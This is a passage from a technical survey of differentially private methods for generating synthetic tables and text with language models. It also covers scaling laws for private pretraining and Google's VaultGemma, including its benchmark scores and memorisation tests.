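Random tables can leak a little information, because the list of categories and the numerical ranges may come from the private data. Tran and Xiong treat these as public, while Afonja and colleagues acknowledge that reading them without adding noise weakens their privacy guarantee. In the Adult dataset, only one of 32,561 people has the Netherlands as their native country, so listing that category reveals that this person is in the data.

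Developers often shuffle the columns during training so that the model does not depend on their order. Under DP, however, Afonja and colleagues mostly got better results with a fixed order. Shuffling also led the single-stage model to produce so many faulty rows that it took about 42 hours, rather than about one, to generate a synthetic version of their airline survey. Tran and Xiong shuffled the columns, which may partly explain why their single-stage model failed completely.

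In *Privately generating tabular data using language models*, Sablayrolles, Wang and Karrer (2023) trained SynLM, a small transformer, from scratch with DP-SGD. They avoided the format problem by having a program supply the column names and using a tree of permitted values to block every invalid continuation.

### Results against marginal methods

SynLM provides the best evidence that a language model trained with DP-SGD can beat AIM. Sablayrolles and colleagues compared the two at ε = 5 on seven datasets, using the average negative log-likelihood of held-out real rows. A lower value means the method assigns real rows a higher probability. SynLM did better on five datasets, tied on one and did worse on the smallest, which had 1,728 rows.

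SynLM scored slightly better than AIM on Adult (18.6 against 18.9) and much better on Covertype (28.5 against 36.2), which has 581,012 rows and 55 columns. Assuming natural logarithms, SynLM gave a typical unseen Covertype row about 2,200 times the probability that AIM did. However, AIM was much more accurate on marginals. Both results can hold because AIM measured at most three columns at a time, while SynLM predicts each value from all the earlier ones in the row. With a large table that has many columns, DP-SGD has more records to learn from and AIM can miss more patterns.

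The two teams that used pretrained models report results that seem to contradict each other. Tran and Xiong fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA and report that their method, DP-LLMTGen, beats marginal methods in most cases at ε = 0.5 and 1. Afonja and colleagues found that marginal methods beat their GPT-2 on most measures at ε = 1.

Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of methods to compare against. Tran and Xiong compared their model with three methods based on marginals (RAP, RAP++ and GSD) but not with AIM or MST. Nnona later ran AIM and MST under Tran and Xiong's protocol. The table shows the AUC of classifiers trained on synthetic versions of Adult at ε = 1. The rows use different classifiers and data splits, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

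| Protocol | Language model | AIM | MST | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Xiong | 0.879 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.931 |
| Afonja and colleagues | 0.616 (GPT-2) | 0.868 | 0.768 | 0.917 |

AIM comes first in both rows. At ε = 0.5, DP-LLMTGen's published accuracy (83.3%) is slightly higher than AIM's in Nnona's run (82.1%). The difference may be chance, since Nnona ran AIM on only one split of the data. In another of Nnona's tests, AIM did no worse at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1 when it generated 1,000 rows.

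Which method does better also depends on the measure. On the airline survey, classifiers trained on AIM's data had an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.778 for the best GPT-2 version. But on a 100-point measure of how well the synthetic data match the real distributions of pairs of columns, GPT-2 scored 80.8 and AIM 46.7. Afonja and colleagues suggest that AIM scored low because 19 of the 24 columns are numerical. The way they divided these columns into intervals may have contributed. On Adult, AIM scored 77.1 on the same measure in their test but 93.1 in Nnona's, which used different intervals.

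Software errors can distort such comparisons even more. During development, Nnona found that a widely available implementation of AIM and MST scrambled the relationships between some columns while leaving each column intact. The error lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.15 to 0.17, more than enough to make a language model look better than AIM.

The difference between Llama 2 and GPT-2 is harder to explain. Llama 2 is much larger, but larger models don't always do better. In Tran and Xiong's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version did worse than the seven-billion one, and they suggest this is because training more parameters adds more noise. Afonja and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's parameters with a low learning rate and did not tune the learning rate or batch size, which Li and colleagues had found to be crucial for private fine-tuning. Raising the privacy budget ε from 1 to 8 increased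 GPT-2's AUC on Adult only from 0.616 to 0.638.

### What pretraining contributes

Adult is one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, so a pretrained model may do well on it without learning much from the private rows. As a check, the table shows Nnona's results at ε = 2 on both Adult and NHANES, a US health survey for which the classifiers predict high blood sugar. The AUC is the average across three kinds of classifier, each trained on about 1,000 rows. Pair error measures how far the distributions of column pairs are from the real ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

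| Source of the rows | Adult, AUC | Adult, pair error | NHANES, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.877 | 0.061 | 0.760 |
| AIM | 0.875 | 0.072 | 0.709 |
| MST | 0.803 | 0.083 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 0.830 | 0.172 | 0.529 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP-SGD (DP-2Stage) | 0.499 | 0.454 | 0.523 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, column names only | 0.837 | 0.305 | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned, with noisy counts | 0.849 | 0.108 | 0.661 |
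| Tab-PE | 0.839 | 0.350 | 0.727 |

Gemini received only a one-line description of the dataset, the column names and the two possible outcomes, with no private data. Even so, classifiers trained on its rows did slightly better than those trained on rows from Qwen, a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had been privately fine-tuned. About 70% of Gemini's rows were exact copies of rows in the public Adult file, nearly all from its first few lines, which appear in many tutorials. A high AUC on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from the private records. Pair error is more informative. Qwen's pair error was much lower than Gemini's, so Qwen probably did learn something about the data from private training, but its error was still more than twice AIM's.

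On NHANES, the fine-tuned Qwen did little better than guessing, while AIM still produced useful data. Qwen may have done worse than on Adult because NHANES is less familiar to the model, or because NHANES has only 2,999 training rows, compared with Adult's 26,048.

Nnona's figures probably underestimate how well private fine-tuning works. The training used batches of only 32, as small as those in Kunwar and Gupta's Enron experiments. It also left out a part of Tran and Xiong's loss that penalises large numerical errors more than small ones. When Nnona applied the same procedure to Llama 2 7B under Tran and Xiong's protocol, the AUC was 0.841, compared with the published 0.879. Most of Nnona's results come from a single split of the data. Nnona also developed a competing method.

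Tran and Xiong tested whether Llama 2 had memorised Adult and another public dataset by asking it to fill in missing values in their rows. Llama 2 did about as well as random choice, while GPT-4 did much better. Llama 2 had therefore probably not memorised the tables, but it could still have learned general facts, such as that husbands are usually men. The quality of the synthetic data fell when Tran and Xiong replaced the column names with labels such as "Feature-1".

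Three of the five datasets appeared after Llama 2's knowledge cutoff. On one of these, a shipping dataset, classifiers trained on the model's rows at ε = 1 had an AUC of 0.45, worse than guessing, compared with 0.69 for GSD. Yet the model's rows matched the real distributions more closely than GSD's did. Matching the distributions closely evidently doesn't guarantee that synthetic data preserves the relationship a classifier needs.

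### Using a model without training it

A developer can also give a language model differentially private statistics instead of training it on private rows. Nnona's method, CoRTeC, puts noisy counts into the prompt and asks an unmodified model for rows that match them. A selection program then keeps the combination of rows that best fits the counts. On both Adult and NHANES, Qwen3-14B produced better data this way than after private fine-tuning with the same ε.

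The counts account for most of the synthetic data's quality. When Nnona generated rows from the same counts with a statistical program and no language model, the average AUC on Adult was 0.861, slightly higher than Qwen's 0.849. The language model mainly contributed information implied by the column names. It improved on the statistical program without the selection step for pairs such as marital status and relationship. But it introduced links that the real data lacked between nearly independent columns in a bank's marketing data, such as education and type of contact. In a test with Gemini and 300 rows, replacing all names with neutral codes raised the pair error from 0.110 to 0.148 and lowered the average AUC from 0.835 to 0.794. A hospital whose columns have obscure internal codes can therefore expect little benefit from a language model.

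Private Evolution is another way to use a model without training it, and works for images and text as well as tables:

1. Ask the model for a set of candidate records.
2. Let each private record vote for the candidate most similar to it.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
4. Keep the candidates with the most votes, have the model produce variations of them, and repeat.

Each person casts one vote per round, so the votes form a histogram like the ones that marginal methods measure. The private records never enter the model, which can run on another company's servers.

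A language model may not be necessary for tables. Tab-PE instead makes simple random changes to the rows. In Nnona's comparison, Tab-PE trained better classifiers than AIM on NHANES, although its pair error on Adult was almost five times AIM's. Nnona also cites Marika Swanberg and colleagues, who adapted Private Evolution to tables with a language model and found that this version did not improve on simple baselines for New York taxi data.

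None of the methods gained its accuracy through obvious leakage. Nnona tried four membership inference attacks on the synthetic rows from AIM, the fine-tuned models and the untrained models. The largest attacker's advantage was 0.06, far below the 0.76 that ε = 2 permits, though stronger attacks might find more leakage.

### Synthetic text

Free text has no columns to count, so methods such as AIM can't be applied to it directly. The usual approach is to fine-tune a pretrained language model on the private documents with DP-SGD, sample new documents from it, and train any other model on the samples by ordinary methods. Everything after the fine-tuning is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget, whereas training each classifier directly on the private documents would use more every time. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues studied this approach in 2023 and found, as cited by Tran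 and Xiong, that training a small number of parameters works better under DP than training them all.

Writing documents is harder to learn than classifying them, because a generator has to learn to predict every word from noisy gradients, while a classifier needs only the patterns that separate a few labels. GPT-2 scored worse on restaurant descriptions and the Enron emails when it was fine-tuned privately, which suggests that private training reduces the quality of the language.

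The strict formatting that caused so much trouble with tables matters less for ordinary prose, because an email with a missing comma is still usable. It matters more for computer code, where one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. Content errors are harder to catch in text than in tables. A program can check a table entry against a list of permitted values and reject "Ad-serv-spouse", but there is no such list for the claims in an email.

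Perplexity does not reliably predict how useful the generated data will be. In Afonja and colleagues' tests on Adult at ε = 1, the GPT-2 first trained on random rows had a perplexity of 2.89 on the values, lower than the 3.05 of the one first trained on the airline survey. Yet classifiers trained on its output did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.489, compared with 0.616 for the other model. The researchers suspect that the random rows resembled the private table so closely that training on the table did little to push the model to learn the real relationships between columns. Developers of synthetic text should therefore test it on its intended task as well as measure perplexity.

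Choosing a generator can use up privacy too. If a developer trains several generators on the same private documents and keeps the best, the reported ε has to cover all of them. In one NHANES experiment, Nnona includes a failed attempt at ε = 2 that produced no release, which brings the experiment's total to as high as ε = 4. Sablayrolles and colleagues limited the problem by tuning SynLM on one dataset and using the same settings for the others.

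Tramèr and colleagues' objection about public pretraining also applies to synthetic text. Gemini's copies of the Adult file came from its pretraining data, and a synthetic email could expose a real person's details in the same way. Anyone who releases synthetic text therefore needs to check it for passages copied from public sources and for leaks from the private documents.

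## Scaling laws for private pretraining

Private fine-tuning leaves a language model's pretraining data unprotected. A developer can protect that data too by using DP-SGD from the first step of pretraining, but then the model has to learn everything, even basic grammar, from noisy gradients. Pretraining is also too expensive to repeat with many different settings. Developers therefore train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose the settings for a large one. Such a formula is called a scaling law. Without privacy, it usually has the form

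loss = E + a/M^α + b/D^β,

where M is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and e^loss is its perplexity. Training takes about 6 · M · D floating-point operations (FLOPs), so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best choice is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters then needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

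This law counts only the total number of tokens. Up to a certain batch size, splitting them into many small batches or fewer large ones makes little difference. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a non-private law that treats batch size and the number of steps separately. This separation matters far more in private training, because DP-SGD adds noise once per step, and a larger batch spreads that noise over more examples.

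### Earlier work on batch size and noise

In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), Anil, Ghazi and colleagues showed how much batch size matters. They privately pretrained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter Google model that learns by filling in masked words. At ε = 5.36, it predicted 60.5% of the masked tokens correctly, compared with about 70% for non-private versions. This took batches of two million examples and about 90 times as many examples in total as a typical non-private run. With batches of 32,768 and the same ε, accuracy was only 38.5%. Raising ε about tenfold, from 1.08 to 10.6, had a smaller effect, improving accuracy from 33.2% to 42.9% with batches of 65,536.

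Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a way to study such runs with much less computation. To choose settings for training an image classifier with batches of 16,384 and σ = 2.5, they trained with batches of 128 and reduced σ by the same factor, which keeps the noise-batch ratio unchanged. The small runs offered practically no privacy, but they showed which settings worked best with the noise, using 1/128 of the computation. This search and a similar one for the batch size and number of steps raised the best accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 from 32% to 39%.

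### The experiments of McKenna and colleagues

McKenna and colleagues applied the same idea to language. They trained BERT models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, always with batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), and also trained without noise. They then smoothed the measured losses and interpolated between them to predict the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.

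The privacy budget enters only afterwards. To find the best settings for a given ε, number of people and compute budget, they:

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use up the compute budget.
2. Calculate with a privacy accountant how much noise each combination needs for the chosen ε.
3. Look up the predicted loss for that amount of noise.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest loss.

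Researchers can therefore use one set of training runs to study almost any ε and dataset size. The calculations assume that each person contributes one sequence and that δ is 10⁻⁸.

McKenna and colleagues also tried adding a simple noise term to the non-private formula, but the resulting formula fitted badly at high noise levels. On logarithmic scales, the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, hardly changing at first, then rising steeply, then levelling off. Ullah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where accuracy held up at ε = 2 but dropped sharply at ε = 0.7.

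### Smaller models and more tokens

The best private models are much smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10²² FLOPs and data from 10⁸ people, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. By the compute formula, the non-private model would train on roughly 170 billion tokens and the private one on 17 trillion, counting repeats.

For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio for private training is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the non-private rule. At a fixed compute budget, model size shrinks only with the square root of this ratio. McKenna and colleagues estimate that private models should be 10 to 50 times smaller than the non-private rule suggests.

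A smaller model is better because it leaves more compute for large batches. With a model ten times smaller, the same compute allows batches ten times larger, which can cut the noise-batch ratio by up to a factor of ten. Larger models also need less noisy gradients. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains this layer by layer. The largest effect that random noise can have on a layer's output grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the largest effect of a clipped gradient stays about the same. A model with layers four times as wide therefore needs half the noise-batch ratio to keep the same balance between signal and noise.

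Ignoring these differences wastes compute. McKenna and colleagues compared three plausible configurations for a compute budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs and data from ten million people. The one closest to the non-private rule, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, did very badly at most values of ε. The optimal settings under the private law matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute. Developers don't need to find the exact optimum, because many combinations of model size, batch size and steps come within 1% of the lowest loss.

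In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter GPT model on 600 million tokens of web text, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. They used ε = 8, with one sequence as the privacy unit. The best private loss was 6.33, compared with 3.86 without privacy, or a perplexity of about 560 instead of 47. The best batch size rose from 32–64 sequences without privacy to 1,024–4,096 with it.

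Privacy alone doesn't explain this large gap. Gaponov and colleagues trained on each of their 586,000 sequences only once. For a million sequences at ε = 16, the best run in McKenna and colleagues' analysis uses each sequence about 640 times. A longer run would need more noise per step, but it could also use much larger batches.

Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaves more like it does at ε = 1 than without privacy. This is because the noise shrinks much more slowly than ε grows. With ten million people, batches of 100,000, and 10,000 steps, a rough calculation gives σ of about 5 at ε = 1 and about 0.2 at ε = 1,000. Once σ falls below about 0.5, ε rises steeply, which Sander and colleagues call the "privacy wall". A σ of 0.2 is well below that threshold, but it still adds noise to every parameter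 at every step.

### Why ε, data and compute must rise together

The table shows the lowest loss that McKenna and colleagues predict for each ε and number of people, assuming enough compute that adding more would help little or not at all.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 10⁶ | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10⁷ | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
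| 10⁸ | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 10⁹ | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

At ε = 1, a model trained on data from ten million people has, on average, the same uncertainty about a masked token as a choice among 42 equally likely candidates. With 100 million people, the number falls to about ten. Over most of the table, increasing the number of people tenfold reduces the loss about as much as increasing ε 16-fold.

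An approximation from Sander and colleagues helps explain this pattern. For N people, batches of B sequences and T steps, they define

η = B · √T / (√2 · N · σ)

and find that, as long as σ is above about 2,

ε ≈ η² + 2η · √ln(1/δ).

Solving the first equation for the noise-batch ratio gives

σ/B = √(T/2) / (N · η).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the batch size. A larger batch now needs proportionally more noise for the same ε, so the noise in the averaged gradient stays the same. Only more people, a larger ε or fewer steps can reduce it. When ε is small, η is nearly proportional to ε, so the noise shrinks as 1/(Nε), as does the relative error of a count in a synthetic table.

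With small batches, the privacy wall keeps σ at around 0.5 or higher for any reasonable ε, so the noise-batch ratio is roughly 0.5/B. Raising ε or adding people hardly helps, because σ is already about as low as it can go, while doubling the batch size nearly halves the ratio. A developer with too little compute for large batches therefore gains little from a generous ε or a huge dataset, just as one with too little data or too small an ε gains little from more compute. Synthetic tabular data has no comparable constraint, since AIM can count a whole dataset with little compute.

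The entry for 10⁸ people and ε = 1 lies near the boundary between the two situations. The best run there has 58,000 steps, for which the formula gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.000015 at any batch size above roughly 135,000 sequences. The best batch size in McKenna and colleagues' analysis is 220,000, just beyond the point where larger batches stop lowering the ratio. The developer could use more compute for additional steps or a larger model, but additional steps require more noise, and a larger model tolerates less noise.

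McKenna and colleagues give two figures for the compute at which this model stops improving. Their main text gives about 10²⁰ FLOPs, with a best model of 114 million parameters, while their table of saturation points gives 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 130 million parameters. They do not explain the 50-fold difference in compute. The lower figure may mark the point where the gains become small and the higher one the point where they stop. The best model size is similar in both cases, and non-private models keep improving well beyond either amount of compute.

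The values at the bottom right of the table are less reliable. Every entry with a loss of 1.66 or less uses a model of about 330 million parameters, which is unlikely to be the best size for such different datasets and privacy budgets. The losses may level off there because the analysis included no larger models, rather than because of privacy.

Batch size also affects the actual risk to individuals. McKenna and colleagues compared runs with the same compute, model size and guarantee (ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁸) but different batch sizes. Some runs had almost the same predicted loss but very different worst-case vulnerability to membership inference. Beyond a certain batch size, both the loss and the vulnerability can only get worse. A developer who makes batches as large as possible may therefore use extra compute and get a less private model.

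### A private model with a billion parameters

As an example, McKenna and colleagues apply their laws to a model with a billion parameters. A developer could train it optimally with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ FLOPs.

By the compute formula, this budget is enough to train on about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. If each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens, the run uses each sequence about 33 times. Under the 20-token rule, a non-private model of the same size would need about 1/800 of the compute. McKenna and colleagues cite non-private scaling laws under which a developer could use the same budget to train a model of about 20 billion parameters on about two billion examples.

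The example is a rough extrapolation. For a billion people, ε = 16 and 10²³ FLOPs, the paper's table lists a recommended model size of only about 330 million parameters. The example still shows how demanding private pretraining is when each person counts as one record, since few companies have text from a billion people. VaultGemma did not need text from so many people because its privacy guarantee protects sequences instead of people.

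### How far the laws can be trusted

The predictions differ most from the experiments in how much they reuse data. The experiments ran for 128,000 steps, slightly less than one pass over the data, so almost every sequence was new to the model. The predicted best run for 10⁸ people and ε = 1 makes about 130 passes. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their results better fit a setting where each person supplies an endless stream of new text and the privacy guarantee covers all of it. If each person supplies only one short sequence, the real losses could be higher than predicted.

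Another assumption is that the noise-batch ratio captures nearly all the effects of batch size. Gaponov and colleagues found some support for this in their language-model runs, where the privacy noise was at least 26 times as large as the ordinary randomness from choosing a batch. But when McKenna and colleagues tested the assumption by training their smallest model at a fixed ratio of 2⁻¹⁵ with different batch sizes, the final loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out several explanations without finding the cause. Sander and colleagues had seen a similar effect on ImageNet and suspected that the randomness of small batches helps training. The resulting error in the scaling laws is probably small, because the loss changed little between batches of 512 and 8,192, and the main experiments used 1,024.

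The laws also depend on the training method. McKenna and colleagues used only the Adam optimiser and warn that a better one could change the best settings. Gaponov and colleagues compared four optimisers and found that the best one depended on the batch size. With each optimiser at its own best batch size, losses differed by at most 0.25 under DP and by up to 0.9 without it, so the choice of optimiser may matter less in private training. The learning rate is harder to carry over from small models. Wang and colleagues found that a standard method fails under DP because it scales each update by its total size, which comes mostly from noise. They instead match the ratio of noise to signal in every layer. This worked on small image models and GPT-2, but their rules cover only wider models, not deeper ones.

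These pretraining results don't apply directly to private fine-tuning, where larger models often do better. In *DP-SelFT* (2026), accuracy on MNLI at ε = 5 rose from 57.5% for the smallest RoBERTa model to 77.7% for the largest. But larger models don't always write better synthetic text. *SynBench* (2025) compared Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and on one dataset the smallest produced the most useful data at every ε up to 4.

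Finally, BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas most current language models predict the next word from the text before it. Google therefore refitted the laws to a next-word model before training VaultGemma. For each model size and noise-batch ratio, the team used seven learning rates to estimate the best one, and five run lengths to estimate how the loss falls with further training. According to *VaultGemma*, the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss. This is good evidence that the method works for next-word prediction, although it comes from a single large run. The laws predict only the average loss over all tokens. Two models with the same loss can differ in factual knowledge and reasoning ability, so developers have to test those separately.

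## VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from its first step

Google used these refitted scaling laws to plan VaultGemma and released its weights for anyone to download in September 2025. Google trained the billion-parameter model on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, its earlier family of open models. The data is mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

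VaultGemma was the largest open model with DP pretraining when it came out, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented it as the proof that DP works at production scale. VaultGemma is much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Google released only the pretrained model, without training it to follow instructions, and it can read just 1,024 tokens at a time, less than two pages of text.

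### Where the computing power went

Training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, that is 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data. The ratio of about 53,000 tokens per parameter is within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 that McKenna and colleagues found best for private training. By the usual formula, the run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Without privacy, a model trained with the same compute under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have about 50 billion parameters.

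Most of this computing power went into reducing the noise. The noise-batch ratio was 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Over a billion coordinates, this gives a noise vector about 0.04 clipping norms long, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most 1 long. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, the noise would have been about 19 long. Smaller batches would have allowed a somewhat smaller σ, but the noise would still have been many times longer than the longest possible average gradient. Even noise of length 0.04 may do harm, because the gradients of half a million texts partly cancel and their average is probably much shorter than 1.

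Each batch was too large for any computer to process at once, so Google spread it over 2,048 of its own AI chips and split it into 64 rounds, according to *VaultGemma*. Google added a share of the noise in each round and updated the model's parameters only after the last round.

Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which saved computation and made room for more sequences in each batch. Shorter sequences weaken the guarantee, because the same ε protects a smaller piece of text. Google packed short documents together and split long ones into several sequences, so a 5,000-token document spans about five sequences, and ε ≤ 2 applies to each separately.

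The guarantee has two gaps. VaultGemma uses the same tokeniser as other Google models, and Google built its list of 256,000 words and word pieces without DP. The ε covers only the final training run, not the smaller runs Google used to choose the settings. Neither gap is likely to reveal much about anyone, since a handful of settings and a list of common word pieces carry little information about a single sequence.

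### What the model can do

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size from 2025, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives the scores in per cent. The last column shows how much of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing VaultGemma kept:

(VaultGemma − guessing) / (Gemma 3 − guessing).

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Share kept |
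|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 11% |
| HellaSwag (how does a scene continue?) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 39% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 66% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given | 80% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 62 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 0% |
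| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 28% |

Raw scores make the loss look smaller than it is. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma's 39.1 is almost two-thirds of the non-private model's 61.0, but a model that picks at random among the four options scores 25. On BoolQ, about 62% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" does as well as VaultGemma. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma is 1.5 points above guessing, about the size of the test's sampling error.

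The shares also vary a lot between benchmarks. The 80% on SIQA means little because Gemma 3 itself scores only 16 points above guessing there. ARC-Easy and PIQA are more informative, and VaultGemma kept roughly 60% of the gain on these. It lost the most on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer from memory instead of recognising it among several options.

### Is private training five years behind?

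In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google concluded from the GPT-2 column that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. GPT-2 was nearly six years old by then, but the bigger problem with the comparison is that the two models are good at different things. GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag and slightly ahead on PIQA. VaultGemma answers almost twice as many trivia questions correctly, perhaps because it was trained on far more text. They are level on ARC-Easy, and their BoolQ scores aren't informative because neither model does better than always answering "yes".

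GPT-2's score of 39.8 on ARC-Challenge is probably not comparable with the others. It is higher than Gemma 3's, and much higher than the scores of similar models in other tests. In *Pythia* (2023), the 1-billion-parameter model scored 24.4% and the 12-billion-parameter model scored 31.8%. The *Xmodel-2 Technical Report* (2024) tested several newer open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and most scored between 28% and 33%. The number of worked examples in the prompt may explain part of the difference. For the same VaultGemma score on HellaSwag, Google's technical report lists zero examples and its model card lists ten.

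Comparing VaultGemma with Pythia instead of GPT-2 makes private training look two years behind rather than five. The 2023 Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 52.1% on ARC-Easy and 66.8% on PIQA, about as well as VaultGemma, which has more than twice as many parameters. The gap in years depends mostly on which older model one picks. The share of Gemma 3's gain is a better summary, although that comparison has problems too.

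### Why Gemma 3 is an imperfect baseline

VaultGemma differs in much more than privacy from Gemma 3 1B, which Google calls its "non-private counterpart". According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to many possible next tokens. This teaches it more than the one token that actually follows. VaultGemma could not have learned this way from a non-private model trained on the same data, because the larger model's probabilities could contain information about individual sequences that would bypass the noise. Losing access to distillation is arguably a real disadvantage of private training, but it isn't an effect of clipping and noise.

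Other differences favour VaultGemma. Gemma 3 1B was trained on only two trillion tokens, so VaultGemma's training took about 26 times as much computation, not counting the larger model used for distillation. Gemma 3's data also included more text in other languages, which helps little on English benchmarks. A non-private model trained with VaultGemma's data and computing power might therefore have beaten Gemma 3 1B, in which case privacy reduces performance more than the table suggests.

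Isolating the effect of DP-SGD would require a non-private model with exactly VaultGemma's size and training data, and no such model has been released. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters.

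### VaultGemma as a base for fine-tuning

VaultGemma avoids the main objection that Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raised against private fine-tuning, because differential privacy covers its pretraining data too. Google recommends it for private fine-tuning in fields such as healthcare and finance. Its usefulness there depends on how well it learns new tasks.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned VaultGemma and three non-private models on a mixture of 75,000 examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on two of the tasks. In AG News, the model sorts news items into four topics, while MNLI has three possible answers.

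| Model and fine-tuning | AG News | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, without DP | 88.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, without DP | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| VaultGemma, ε = 5 | 47.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, ε = 5 | 74.7% | 58.0% |

When fine-tuned without DP, VaultGemma nearly matches Gemma 3 on news topics but stays 20 points behind on MNLI, which requires more understanding of language. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, since VaultGemma's accuracy on MNLI rose to 63.9% when Noor and colleagues clipped the gradients without adding noise.

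In the third row, the only one where DP covers both stages of training, VaultGemma does no better than guessing on MNLI. This result probably exaggerates how much DP reduces accuracy, because the batches contained only 64 examples and the learning rate was low, a combination that Li, Tramèr and colleagues had found to work badly under DP. But Gemma 3 still learned something with the same settings, so a weaker base model seems to make private fine-tuning harder.

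### What Google's memorisation test found

Private training made VaultGemma less accurate, but it should also make the model reproduce less of its training data. Google sampled about a million passages evenly from the parts of the training corpus, gave each model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, although newer models did so less often. VaultGemma reproduced none, even though Google trained it with the older Gemma 2 recipe.

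Zero cases in a million is strong evidence that the model rarely memorises ordinary passages. If the true rate were above three in a million, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time. But any model is unlikely to memorise a passage that occurs once in 13 trillion tokens, and an even sample of a corpus consists largely of such passages.

This kind of test can also miss memorized text. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) constructed a model that never completes a certain text when given the text's beginning but produces all of it in response to a different prompt. Their construction requires someone who controls the training and wants to hide the text, so it gives little reason to doubt Google's result.

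### What happens with repeated text

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that a model is especially likely to memorise. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the public Pile corpus. They left out passages that have several possible continuations or repeat themselves. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens in a single attempt.

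| Model | Exactly | With up to 10% of tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

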